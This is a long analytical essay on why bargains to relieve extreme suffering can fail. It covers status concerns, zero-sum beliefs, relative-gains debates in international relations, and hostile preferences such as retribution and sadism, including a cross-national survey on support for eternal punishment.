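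Most players were willing to lose a place in the ranking to help someone poorer. Even players in second-to-last place chose to help the person below them at least half the time. This supports the view that concern for status doesn't rule out relief, though the stakes were tiny, and the ranks were random and lasted only one round.

Kuziemko and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in opinions about the minimum wage, which was $7.25 an hour at the time. They surveyed 489 American workers in late 2010, and about 79 percent wanted it raised. Support was lowest among people earning between $7.26 and $8.25. A rise might have increased their pay, but it would also have left them sharing the lowest legal wage with workers who had been earning less. Across the whole sample, their support was 9 percentage points lower after adjusting for wages alone, but this difference was not statistically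 significant. It was 16 points lower within the lower-paid half of the sample, and about 14 points lower in the full sample after also adjusting for characteristics such as sex, race, education and politics, and both of these differences were significant. Fear of losing their jobs did not explain the gap.

Attempts to replicate last-place aversion in the laboratory have had mixed results. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments from two leading journals, with samples large enough to have at least a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Last-place aversion was among the seven that failed to replicate, according to FORRT's *Last-Place Aversion* entry in an online atlas of replications. Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020), in *Last word not yet spoken*, also failed to find the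 effect with the original design, but found it when players kept the same rank from round to round, which is closer to real life. They also found that people at most ranks disliked seeing ranks reversed.

*Rank reversal aversion inhibits redistribution across societies* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2017) provides further evidence of that more general dislike. Participants accepted or rejected transfers between other people. Adults in several cultures were twice as likely to reject a transfer if it reversed the recipients' and givers' ranks. The aversion was exceptionally strong among nomadic Tibetan herders who had little contact with markets, and it appeared in children between the ages of six and seven. This aversion would not lead people to oppose David's gains until he caught up with Clara. But it could lead bystanders to oppose full equality even if their own rank was safe.

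Survey answers about income suggest a stronger attachment to position. Harvard Magazine reported that Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. Respondents chose, for instance, between having an income of $50,000 while others had $25,000 and having $100,000 while everyone else had more. For income, 48 percent preferred to have the smaller amount but more than others.

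The survey behind that figure asked people to imagine everybody else overtaking them, which is much more threatening than an improvement for someone who remains far behind. The choices were also hypothetical. The figure therefore does not mean that nearly half the respondents would refuse relief to people in agony. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?*, a critique of such surveys, argues that the answers depend on how the questions are asked and how much the respondents know, and that people show more interest in real income than in relative income when they make actual choices.

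People also care more about their relative position in some things than in others. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a survey of a random sample of Swedes. On average, they cared a great deal about having a higher income or a better car than others, but much less about having more leisure or a safer car. Freedom from torment seems closer to safety than to a luxury car. If so, even people who are very competitive about money may not feel worse off when others stop suffering.

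### When people wrongly expect to lose

Some opposition to relief looks like a concern for status but comes from a mistake. A person may sincerely want everyone to be better off but believe that another group's gain must be their own loss. This belief makes them overestimate what relief would take from them, and accurate information could correct the estimate. It would not change the mind of someone who already knows that relief takes nothing from them and objects because it narrows the gap between them and the people it helps.

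Brown, Jacoby-Senghor and Raymundo (2022), in *If you rise, I fall*, investigated the mistaken beliefs in nine studies with 4,197 participants. In one study, 594 white Americans read about proposals such as a plan by banks to lend $7.3 billion more to Latino homebuyers without changing the total lent to white homebuyers. They rated the effect on white people's access to loans, jobs or other resources from −3 (great harm) to 3 (great improvement). The correct answer was 0. On average, they gave −0.50 to proposals that helped the disadvantaged group, 0.47 to proposals that took resources away from it, and 0.25 to doing nothing.

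Participants may have been thinking about their group's relative position when they answered. To test this, Brown and colleagues asked another 399 people to compare white people's future chances with white people's past chances, and the error remained. It became much smaller when both groups were white. In a study of 387 white men, raising the loans of the group that received less scored −0.32 if its members were Latino and −0.13 if they were white. The participants' politics, prejudice and general belief in a zero-sum society did not explain the results.

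In later experiments, Brown and colleagues put people into invented groups and let their votes affect their pay. Members of the advantaged group sometimes voted for policies that would leave both groups with less, and were more likely to do so if they misjudged the policies' effects. Participants kept misjudging them even after an intervention meant to help them compare policies more carefully. The Californian news organisation CalMatters (2022) quotes the researchers as calling the misperception "stubbornly persistent, resisting both reason and incentivization".

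A vote to make both groups poorer could also come from a true positional preference. Brown and colleagues mention earlier research on "Vladimir's choice", in which people knowingly accept less for their own group so that it stays further ahead of another. Offering a guarantee could help distinguish this preference from a mistaken fear of loss. If white homebuyers fear that they will lose loans, the banks could promise to cover any losses. People who were merely mistaken should accept if they trust the promise, while anyone who wanted to preserve the gap would still object. Keeping the promise would cost the banks little because the feared losses would not occur.

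Zero-sum beliefs can make people support some kinds of help and oppose others. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents on whether one side's gains tend to come at the other's expense between ethnic groups, income classes, citizens and noncitizens, and trading countries. Respondents who saw more of these relationships as zero-sum were more likely to support redistribution from rich to poor, affirmative action for women and African Americans, and tighter limits on immigration. People who think the rich gained at the expense of the poor have a reason to support redistribution, while people who think immigrants gain at their expense have a reason to keep them out. A zero-sum outlook could therefore help or hinder relief, depending on whom people blame for the suffering and who they think would lose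 if it ended.

Some people also have good grounds for such beliefs. Chinoy and colleagues found more zero-sum thinking among Black respondents than in any other racial group, and more among Black respondents with enslaved ancestors than among those without. They describe slavery as inherently zero-sum, or arguably worse. People whose families had risen in the income ranking over the generations showed less zero-sum thinking. In international data, people who had lived through faster economic growth in their first 20 years also showed less. These are correlations, but they suggest that growth may weaken the belief that others' gains are one's own losses, even though it cannot give everyone a higher rank.

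### Status that depends on degrading others

The four-person example assumes that Clara's standing depends only on how her welfare compares with David's. Under slavery or a rigid caste system, it may depend on what she is allowed to do to him. If her status consists in being David's master, freeing him would take all of it away, even if his welfare were −900, far below hers.

Relief might remain possible even then. Clara might stop beating David, or let him have medicine and rest, as long as he kept obeying her. Supporters of relief would face an ugly choice between accepting a less painful servitude and holding out for his freedom. But if masters show their rank through beatings, every reduction in cruelty threatens that rank, and Clara could resist relief without hating David. She might accept some other mark of superiority instead, whereas someone who wanted him to suffer for its own sake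 would not.

A milder form of this problem arose in Jackson, Mississippi, and led to the US Supreme Court case *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), whose opinions the legal publisher Justia reproduces. The city had five public swimming pools, four for white residents and one for Black residents. A federal court declared the city's segregation unconstitutional in 1962, and Jackson eventually integrated its parks, auditoriums, golf courses and zoo. But it closed four of the pools to everyone and gave up its lease on the fifth, which the owner, the YMCA, then ran for white people only. Two of the closed pools were in white neighbourhoods, and the city kept them in good repair.

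Shortly after the 1962 ruling, a local newspaper quoted the mayor as saying "we are not going to have any intermingling". The city told the courts that it could not run integrated pools safely or economically. But to serve as many people as possible, it had previously charged swimmers only 10 or 20 cents and accepted a combined loss of about $11,700 a year on three of the pools. Justice Byron White, who dissented, pointed out that the city was assuming residents would refuse to pay to swim with neighbours of another race, or would attack them. Either way, hostility to sharing the pools led to their closure. White thought the city was expressing an official policy that Black people were "unfit to associate with whites".

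The Court upheld the closures by five votes to four. Writing for the majority, Justice Hugo Black acknowledged some evidence that the city had acted because it opposed integration, but he also found substantial evidence for its stated reasons. He held that closing the pools to everyone did not deny Black residents equal protection, and that courts should not strike down a law solely because of the legislators' motives. Eisenberg (1986) notes in the encyclopedia entry *Palmer v. Thompson 402 U.S. 217 (1971)* that decisions in 1976 and 1977 undermined the Court's view that motive is irrelevant.

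The closures are weaker evidence than they seem of how much white residents would sacrifice for status. Justice William Douglas, another dissenter, thought they probably hurt poor people more than rich ones. People with access to a private pool gave up very little, so those who made the decision may not have lost much themselves.

The mayor was willing to spend public money on Black residents if the races stayed apart. In May 1963 he announced plans to build them a new clubhouse and library, along with other recreational facilities. He also mentioned a proposed $100,000 swimming pool, but said the city could not go ahead with it while there was a threat of "racial disturbances". Better separate facilities would have narrowed the material gap without admitting Black residents to places reserved for white residents. The city's offer fits the pattern in the four-person example, in which people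 who care about status accept improvements for those below them but resist equality. But the city also made the pool conditional on Black residents' not pressing for equality.

Douglas quoted appeal judges who feared that the closures would discourage further protests, because Black residents now knew they could lose even segregated facilities by objecting to segregation. Justice Harry Blackmun, who voted with the majority, saw no sign of this effect, since Jackson's other recreational facilities had stayed open to everyone. If the appeal judges were right, destroying a shared good can preserve a dominant group's status and also make others afraid to challenge it.

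## When rivals care about who gains more

A party may refuse a profitable deal because a rival would gain more from it. The party may fear that the rival will later use the larger gain to threaten or attack it. This concern is instrumental, because the party wouldn't mind the rival's gain if it were sure of being safe. Alternatively, the party may value staying ahead for its own sake, as people who care about social status do, which makes the concern intrinsic. Both concerns can lead to the same refusal, but they call for different remedies.

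Suppose a deal would give A 10 and B 4, and each party values it by subtracting half of the other's gain from its own. A values the deal at 10 − 2 = 8 and B values it at 4 − 5 = −1, so B refuses and neither gets anything. If A gives B 2 of its 10, A has 8 and B has 6. A then values the deal at 8 − 3 = 5 and B values it at 6 − 4 = 2, so both accept. They would both accept any transfer between about 0.7 and 5.3.

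If each side gives the other's gain full weight as a loss to itself, the product of the two weights reaches 1, the limit in the general test for mutual gain, so no division pleases both. An equal split of 7 each leaves both indifferent, and any other division displeases one as much as it pleases the other.

B may turn down 4 because it is holding out for a bigger share, even if it doesn't care how much A gains. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) emphasises that a bigger share of a fixed good for one side always means a smaller share for the other. B's refusal shows a concern for relative gains only if B knows that no better offer is coming.

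### Grieco on fear as a limit to cooperation

Scholars of international relations argued over relative gains in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Realists and liberal institutionalists agreed that states exist in anarchy, meaning no authority above them can protect them or enforce their promises. Institutionalists thought international institutions could still help states cooperate, for example by providing information and making commitments more credible.

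Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied for the realists that cheating is not the only obstacle to cooperation. Even if everyone keeps the agreement, a state has to worry that its partner will gain more. Grieco took this from the realist Kenneth Waltz, who wrote that insecure states must ask "Who will gain more?" Waltz warned that a state that gains twice as much as another may use the difference to damage or destroy the other.

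Grieco calls states "defensive positionalists" because they compare gains out of fear that others will become stronger. He allows that some states may be "negative altruists", who want the gap to be in their own favour, but thinks that all states are defensive positionalists. His main claim is therefore about instrumental concern with relative gains. The institutionalists he was answering expected relative gains to matter less often. By his account, Robert Keohane thought that concern about them might impede cooperation only when states pursued positional goods such as status, and Charles Lipson expected such concern only in security relationships.

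In Grieco's formula, a state values a deal at V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's, and k is a positive number that measures how sensitive the state is to the gap. With k = 1, B values the original deal at 4 − 6 = −2. This is twice the −1 found above because the formula becomes 2(V − 0.5W), which puts a weight of 0.5 on the partner's gain. In general the equivalent weight is k/(1 + k), so k = 3 gives a weight of 0.75. The weight stays below 1 however large k becomes, so two states with these preferences can always find a division that both accept, provided they can transfer gains. An equal split is the simplest because it removes the gap.

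The formula is therefore less pessimistic than the theory it was meant to express. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, makes a related criticism. Grieco writes that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or sharply limit its commitment if it believes its partners are gaining more. Yet under the formula, a state with k = 0.7 that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and should accept. Lieshout also objects that Grieco neglects the status quo, since a state that faces certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more.

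Grieco's own examples suggest that transfers can work. Studies he cites suggest that a European plan for monetary union broke down in the 1970s because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining disproportionately. Italy and Ireland later received special subsidies to attract them to its successor, the European Monetary System. When Norway hesitated over a Nordic economic union, Sweden offered to provide most of the money for a development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry.

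### Powell on the cost of using force

Grieco's formula takes a state's sensitivity to gaps as given. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) explains that sensitivity by the constraints states face. In his model, two states can trade or fight, and each wants only to do as well as possible for itself. A state that gains more from trade becomes stronger in war. Cooperation can collapse if the expected losses from fighting are small enough to make war worth considering, because the weaker state then has to worry about the gap. The states can cooperate when those losses are too large for either to use a relative gain to conquer the other.

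A simplified example, with numbers that are not Powell's, shows how this can happen. A and B each start with 10. The winner of a war would take everything, and fighting would cost each side F. While the two are equally rich, each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 10 − F to each and neither attacks. The deal would raise A to 20 and B to 14. Suppose this lead gives A a 75 percent chance of winning. War is then worth 0.75 × 34 − F = 25.5 − F to A, which is more than 20 if F is below 5.5. B would expect only 8.5 − F, less than the 10 it started with.

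If A is sure to attack, B should therefore refuse the deal when F is below 5.5 and accept it when F is higher. This is true even though B puts no weight on A's wealth. A could also exploit its lead without fighting. If F is 1, A could demand wealth under threat of war and accept no less than the 24.5 that war is worth to it. B would then have at most 9.5.

B's refusal also hurts A, which would rather have 20 than 10. A would promise not to attack, but B has no reason to believe the promise, since A would gain from attacking once it had the money. Powell (2004) describes this kind of commitment problem as a reason bargaining can break down even when everyone has complete information. An instrumental concern is thus mainly a problem for the third premise of the cheap-compromise argument, that parties can make bargains and keep them. It does not require values that depend on how others fare.

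Military competition can also limit cooperation when neither side makes a large relative gain. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and whose arms also influence how they settle disputes. They can cooperate by arming less, but what Fearon calls a "war constraint" limits how far they can do so. Arms bought for deterrence make peace less valuable to the state that pays for them, which can make attacking more tempting, so its rival needs more arms too.

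In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco accepted that Powell's model was constructive but argued that it left out other important reasons for caring about relative gains. An intrinsic wish to be ahead would be one such reason, since it could persist even if war became impossible.

### Snidal on larger numbers of states

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when more states are involved. If a deal gives A 10 units and B 4, B falls 6 behind A but moves 4 ahead of every state that takes no part. A state that refuses unequal deals may also fall behind rivals that accept them.

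Snidal's result is consistent with the stricter n-party threshold, under which a larger group makes agreement harder. That threshold applies to parties that resent each rival separately, whereas Snidal's states spread a fixed amount of concern over all the others, so each rival counts for less in a larger group.

The table applies both assumptions to the original deal, without the transfer. The total weight is 0.5 in the shared version, and the weight on each rival is 0.5 in the separate version. Only A and B gain.

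| Number of parties | B's valuation, shared concern | Loss to each outsider, shared concern | B's valuation, separate concerns | Loss to each outsider, separate concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | no outsiders | −1 | no outsiders |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −1 | 7 |
| 11 | 3.5 | 0.7 | −1 | 7 |

With shared concern, adding a third party is enough to make B accept. Even if B gave its rivals' average gain full weight, it would accept in a group of four or more. With separate concerns, adding parties doesn't change B's decision, because A's gain of 10 bothers it just as much.

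The two results also differ in whose consent a deal needs. Snidal's states can cooperate in pairs without asking anyone else, whereas the n-party test requires everyone to gain. If each outsider had a veto, A and B would have to compensate them all. With 11 parties and shared concern, the parties' valuations add up to 7, so some division of the 14 units would please everyone. With separate concerns, they add up to −56, so no division would please everyone.

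Snidal's critics doubted that his result describes real states. Grieco complained that Snidal had used his assumptions to avoid the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a proof that the effect still shrinks without the assumptions Grieco disliked. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, challenged two other assumptions. He argued that states compare percentage gains, and that new states now appear because old ones break up, as the Soviet Union did. He showed that relative-gain concerns can often still inhibit cooperation under these conditions as the number of states increases. Comparing percentages can also change which party objects. If A starts with 1,000 and B with 100, the deal makes A 1 percent richer and B 4 percent richer, so A may be the one that worries.

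Cooperation is therefore safer in a world of many powers if they are similar in strength and can make deals without everyone's consent. The number of powers matters much less if one of them is the main threat to the rest. If B fears only A, adding nine weak states does not reduce that fear. Snidal allowed that relative gains might affect the pattern of cooperation when a few states are most central. A worldwide agreement on relief could be harder to reach than a series of smaller ones, because any power that resented or feared the beneficiaries could veto it.

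### Relief that strengthens a rival

When rivals care about who gains more, a bargain over relief can fail even if nobody wants the victims to suffer. The payment may strengthen the party that receives it, and so may the relief itself. Freed prisoners can work or fight for the state that held them, and outside help for hungry people can save their government money.

These two effects have different consequences when the direct cost of relief is low. In the earlier payment example, supporters valued 100 units of relief at 200, and a non-hostile opponent wanted at least 10. Suppose each unit of payment also causes the supporters to lose security they value at 0.5. They can then pay at most 133, which is still far more than 10. Cheap relief needs only a small payment, which does little to strengthen the opponent. But if each unit of relief strengthens the opponent enough that the supporters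 lose security they value at 3, they would refuse the relief even if it were free, because they would lose 300 in security to gain relief worth 200.

Britain gave a reason of this second kind during the Second World War. By the summer of 1940, Germany had occupied much of western Europe, and Britain was blockading German-held territory. Herbert Hoover, the former US president, and others wanted to send food through the blockade to civilians. Winston Churchill rejected such proposals in the House of Commons on 20 August 1940, though he acknowledged that their supporters had the best of motives. He argued that Germany could use food to make war. "Fats are used to make explosives," he said, adding that potatoes could become motor fuel and that milk went into plastics for aircraft. Even food that reached civilians would relieve Germany of its responsibility to feed them.

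Churchill did not want these people to go hungry. He promised that food would reach all of Europe, including Germany and Austria, as soon as Nazi power was broken. Letting the ships through would have taken little from Britain directly, so an estimate of Britain's direct losses would have missed his main objection. But Britain was fighting for survival, and few rivals have such strong reason to fear each other's gains.

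Britain made an exception for Greece after a famine there in the winter of 1941–42. Swedish ships brought Canadian wheat, and Swedish and Swiss representatives supervised its distribution with the Red Cross. The occupying powers agreed to leave the food to Greek civilians. Supervision addressed the fear that the enemy would take the food, though public pressure and sympathy for an ally also influenced Britain's decision.

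### What can reassure a rival

A guarantee resolves an instrumental concern if it stops the richer party from using its gain as a weapon. In the war example, an outside power could promise to defend B, or to punish an attacker so severely that F rose above 5.5. B could then accept the original 10 and 4 without any transfer. A promise from A alone would not be enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that superintelligent AI could make contracts iron-clad. If they are right, this would remove much of the instrumental problem, but parties would still have to feel safe while setting up the enforcement system.

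Without a reliable guarantee, the parties can balance the package. A transfer of 3 would leave A and B with 17 each, so they would have even odds in a war and neither would have a reason to start one. Balance may require unequal wealth if one party is better at turning wealth into weapons.

A third possibility is to compensate the recipient with something that gives it no power. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* describes how states choose between spending the wealth from trade on things like schools and health care and spending it on military technology. Medicine and clean water can't be turned into missiles, but if the recipient would have bought them anyway, the gift frees money for missiles, which was part of Churchill's objection to sending food. Something the recipient would never have bought, such as the restoration of a monument, frees no money for its military, but the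 recipient still has to want it enough to agree to the deal.

A guarantee that A will never attack doesn't help if B wants to be ahead for its own sake. If B counts each unit of A's gain as an intrinsic loss of 0.5, it still values the original deal at −1 with the guarantee, because A still gets 10. Paying A in harmless goods can help only if B wants superiority in military power alone, because otherwise B still minds A's prosperity.

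Balancing the gains can satisfy a party with a mild intrinsic concern about who gains more. The transfer of 2 made the deal worthwhile for B at a weight of 0.5, whatever the reason for that weight. But when both parties put full weight on each other's gains, even an equal split gives neither a reason to sign. If both insist on coming out ahead, no package or guarantee can satisfy them.

### Evidence from attitudes to trade

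Research on trade suggests that concerns about relative gains are often instrumental. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield found that free trade was more common within military alliances than across them, as we would expect if states worried about how their trading partners would use the gains. Yeung and Quek (2022) review this finding and several experiments on public opinion in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*. In one experiment, Americans most supported trade restrictions when the United States did relatively badly against a partner that was both rich and an enemy.

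Yeung and Quek ran a survey experiment during the trade war between China and the United States. When both countries stood to gain, respondents wanted the United States to gain more. When the other country stood to lose, concern about its losses offset this preference, even if that country was China. People who valued superiority above all should have liked such a deal better, since it would put their country further ahead. But the respondents were judging hypothetical policies, and governments may care less about a rival's losses than the public does.

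An earlier experiment by Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim, which Yeung and Quek also describe, held American job gains constant and varied the effect on jobs in the partner country. This made no difference to support for the policy across the whole sample. But two groups were more opposed to a policy that helped both countries: people who saw trade as a zero-sum contest for jobs, and people with a strong "social dominance orientation", a preference for some groups to rank above others. Accurate information might reassure the first group, but the second group's concern is closer to intrinsic, and a guarantee that the partner's gains were harmless would not address it.

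## When a party wants its enemies to suffer

A hostile preference is a wish, held for its own sake, that certain others fare badly. Much cruelty is instrumental instead. A government that tortures prisoners only to frighten its opponents would lose nothing by switching to a painless method that frightened them just as much. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), David Althaus and colleagues attribute much of the torture in the camps and prisons of Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union, Mao's China and the Khmer Rouge to deterrence, social control and the extraction of information. But the suffering often seems to have exceeded what those purposes required, which suggests that some of the people responsible also wanted it as punishment.

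### Retribution, group hatred and sadism

Hostile preferences differ in what they aim at, whom they target and whether any amount of suffering would be enough.

| Preference | What the party wants | For whom | What might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retributive wish | Suffering that a wrongdoer deserves | People the party believes are guilty | A completed sentence, unless the party thinks they deserve endless punishment |
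| Group hatred | A group's misery, subjection or disappearance | Members of the group, whatever they have done | Separation or subjection in some cases, only suffering in others |
| Sadism | Suffering itself | Possibly anyone | A limited amount if the desire works like an appetite, otherwise nothing |

Retributivists hold that a wrongdoer's suffering is good in itself. According to research that Althaus and colleagues cite, most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive. But most people want to punish only a fairly small number of serious wrongdoers, and they don't want the punishment to be extreme or permanent. Buhler (2025), in *Understanding Sadism*, quotes a research review finding that players in economic games take revenge even on partners they know they will not meet again.

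A wish for retribution depends on believing that the target is guilty, so proof of innocence should end it. Such proof doesn't sway someone who hates a whole group, because they treat membership itself as the offence. The two motives often mix. For example, a fanatical movement may hold that everyone who rejects its doctrine is guilty, which turns a wish for just punishment into hatred of most of humanity.

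Buhler uses "sadism" for any intrinsic preference that there be more suffering, even when the victim supposedly deserves it. In the table, the word means only a desire for suffering that doesn't depend on beliefs about the victim's guilt or group. Buhler's clearest examples are criminals who devised elaborate tortures for strangers, sometimes knowing they would kill the victims soon afterwards. He warns that much behaviour only looks sadistic. For example, a bullfighting crowd may lack empathy for the bull and enjoy the spectacle without wanting the animal to be in pain.

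The difference matters for bargaining. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, points out that fictional violent entertainment has no victims, but that future simulations might contain minds that can feel. Spectators who only want the spectacle would lose nothing if programmers made those minds unable to feel, but a sadist in the strict sense would lose the suffering they wanted, and might demand proof that the pain was real.

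Spite is closely related to wanting one's enemies to suffer. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, a companion essay by Buhler, describes a spiteful agent as one that wants to frustrate other agents' preferences, whether or not this hurts them. Spite can therefore threaten a bargain even when the spiteful party is indifferent to the victims. Supporters of relief want it very much, so a party that is spiteful towards them has a reason to refuse it.

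### Why relief itself is the loss

Hostile preferences are the strongest objection to the cheap-compromise argument because the relief from suffering that supporters want is itself a loss to the opponent. A party concerned about status or security objects to something that usually accompanies relief, such as a smaller lead or a stronger rival, and negotiators can often separate the relief from these effects.

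In the four-person status example, David's welfare could rise from −1000 to −10 without making Clara worse off, because she cared about her lead only up to 50 points. Suppose instead that Clara hates David and values each point of his suffering at a tenth of a point of her own welfare. The same improvement is now as bad for her as losing 99 points of her own welfare. Keeping her rank, or even raising her own welfare by 990 points to preserve her lead, would still leave David suffering less than she wanted. A guarantee that he would never threaten her would not help either, since she isn't afraid of him.

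Better technology does not help either, since it reduces only the resources needed to remove the suffering. In a discussion of the fanaticism essay, Althaus contrasts fanatics with people who value wild nature for its beauty and who, like Tomasik's deep ecologists, might accept a deal to "keep the ecology, remove the suffering". Supporters would have to offer a hostile party something it wanted more than the suffering, and it might demand a great deal.

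The objection applies fully only to parties who want extreme suffering. If a man wants his enemy to spend ten years in an ordinary prison, he loses nothing when supporters of relief insist that the guards not torture the prisoner. Many people with hostile wishes may be like him. The cheap-compromise argument requires only that they agree to remove the worst suffering, so the strength of the objection depends on how many people want their enemies to suffer that much.

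### A survey on eternal punishment

Althaus and colleagues surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Among other things, they asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and what share deserves unbearable pain forever. They analysed the answers of the 1,084 participants who passed two attention checks, said they had answered with complete honesty, gave a valid age or birth year, and gave roughly compatible answers to those two questions, meaning percentages that added up to no more than 110.

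Participants rated three statements on a seven-point scale:

- If there were no hell, people ought to build one, so that everyone who is evil suffers terribly and without end.
- The respondent would, if able, create a system that made deserving people feel unbearable pain forever.
- The world should have a system of that kind.

People often agree with dramatic statements without much thought, so the main results use a stricter measure that combines three answers. It counts only people who agreed with the statement, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of the world's people deserve unbearable pain forever. The table gives the range across countries in each group.

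| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |

More than half of the participants said that at least 1 percent of all people deserve unbearable pain forever, and a quarter said at least 7 percent. One percent of humanity is roughly 80 million people, so if these respondents thought about what the percentage meant, they had more than a few famous tyrants in mind.

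Wanting to create hell correlated only moderately with other dark attitudes. Its rank correlation with a questionnaire measure of sadism was 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Althaus and colleagues chose a questionnaire with no items about people deserving to suffer, so the correlation does not come from both measures asking about that. Correlations with several items on fanaticism ranged from 0.26 to 0.37. The highest was with the view that society should always uphold the respondent's core principles, whether or not other people agree. With a correlation of 0.25, many people who want hell could still not be sadists. This fits the wording of the three statements, which all concern people who are evil or deserve their fate.

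#### How far to trust the answers

Althaus and colleagues call the results concerning but list many reasons for caution. The questions were abstract and hypothetical, and people's answers to such questions are unreliable. Some participants may have rushed to earn more per hour and treated the questions as a chance to express disapproval of evil people.

Many answers were also inconsistent. When the statement about creating hell was considered alone, 18 to 20 percent of the American and British samples agreed with it, compared with 51 to 57 percent in the other four countries. In Pakistan, 51 percent agreed, but only 25 percent also chose "Forever", and only 10.5 percent met all three conditions. Some of those who agreed but did not meet all three conditions may have thought of hell as a deterrent. Such people have no hostile preference, since they would be happiest if hell frightened everyone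 and stayed empty.

The strict measure removes much of this noise, but not all. "Forever" was one of 11 durations, three of the seven points on the scale counted as agreement, and almost any position on the percentage slider qualified, so someone who clicked at random would meet the conditions about 4 percent of the time. The reported rates are well above that. Someone who habitually picks the most extreme option would pass more easily, although the check on the two percentages should catch some of these people.

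Another problem is that the exclusions removed nearly two-thirds of the respondents. Only 13 percent of the Pakistani sample remained, so Pakistan's low rate of retributive answers is poor evidence that Pakistanis are less punitive than Turks or Saudis. Still stricter criteria, which kept 748 people, gave similar but somewhat less retributive results. The participants also came from online panels that do not represent their countries. For instance, 39 percent of the Americans recruited through the main panel were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 percent of those from another panel, which was much closer to the share in representative surveys. Professional translators worked on the questionnaire, but the words may still have meant different things in different languages.

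The survey makes it hard to maintain that almost nobody wants extreme suffering for others, but even if every answer was sincere, it did not measure how much anyone would give up to see the guilty suffer. A respondent who agreed strongly might abandon the idea for a modest sum, or for nothing if a neighbour were among those who would suffer. The hostility cost in the first test for a bargain is an amount of resources, so negotiators cannot estimate it from agreement on a seven-point scale.

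Althaus and colleagues point out that most people who endorse torture on a questionnaire would be unable to carry it out themselves. But with a sufficiently powerful AI, they might only have to state the preference, since the AI would ask what they wanted and then do it.

### Are fanatics poor trading partners?

Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a readiness to use any means, including brutal violence. They argue that people with such values would gain little from moral trade and might refuse it altogether.

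Althaus and colleagues base part of their argument on the Forethought essay's idea of resource-compatible values, such as bliss and wisdom, which one society can satisfy together. They say fanatical values are typically resource-incompatible with those of others. Their example is Nazi ideology, which required the elimination of all Jews and other supposedly inferior people, so no hybrid society could satisfy both the Nazis and the Jews. They add that fanatics tend to have "fussy" preferences. A strict fundamentalist may object to homosexuality, divorce, music and most books, and might regard a galaxy full of blissful digital minds as an abomination. Fanatics may also never feel they have enough. Most selfish people would be content with a galaxy or two, but a fanatic might want every atom in the universe to obey the doctrine.

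#### Wanting a group gone

Wanting a group gone is different from wanting it to suffer, so the Nazi example proves less about relief than it seems to. A party that wants a group out of its territory could accept the group living safely elsewhere. In a future with many habitable worlds, the two sets of values might be almost fully compatible. A party that wants no members of the group to exist anywhere could not accept such a settlement, and its victims have every reason to fight, but its goal doesn't require keeping them alive and in pain.

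Christian doctrine contains a similar contrast. Some believers hold that God will torment unredeemed souls forever, while others, called annihilationists, hold that God destroys these souls at death. People who modelled their own aims on the second belief might commit mass murder, but they would have no reason to keep their victims alive in torment. A cheap compromise could then fail to save the victims' lives but still prevent their extreme suffering.

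The desire to be rid of enemies and the desire to make them suffer often occur together. The Nazi camps tortured people as well as killing them, and a movement that regards its enemies as evil may not be content with their absence. Negotiators would need to know which desire matters more to the party. One way to find out is to offer exile or separation. If the separation is complete and safe, only a party that wants suffering has a reason to refuse.

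#### Finite and endless punishment

A similar distinction applies to time. Suppose technology could keep a prisoner alive for a million years, and a party believes the prisoner deserves 50 years of agony. That belief is appalling, but the party doesn't object to relief for the other 999,950 years. Supporters of relief could secure it for those years by covering only the direct cost. If the party instead wants the agony to last forever and cares equally about every year, relief in any year carries a hostility cost.

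Althaus and colleagues are less worried by Naraka, the nearest equivalent to hell in Buddhism and Hinduism, than by the Christian and Islamic hells. Souls stay in Naraka only until they have exhausted their bad karma, and their suffering is a natural consequence of their actions rather than a punishment that someone thinks is good to inflict.

A limit on each punishment does not limit the total suffering if the party keeps finding new people to punish. Althaus and colleagues describe "purity spirals", in which members of a movement compete to prove their loyalty by proposing ever crueller punishments and ever wider definitions of the enemy. Stalin had Trotskyists executed, and the Islamic State murdered other Muslims for insufficient piety. A deal with such a movement about its present enemies would not protect people it declares enemies later.

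#### Refusing to bargain

Fanatics may also see any compromise as a betrayal. Psychologists use the term "sacred values" for commitments that people refuse to weigh against anything else. If the punishment of the wicked is sacred to a party, its hostility cost is infinite and no payment would persuade it to compromise. Research cited by Althaus and colleagues found that attempts to bargain over sacred values can even backfire.

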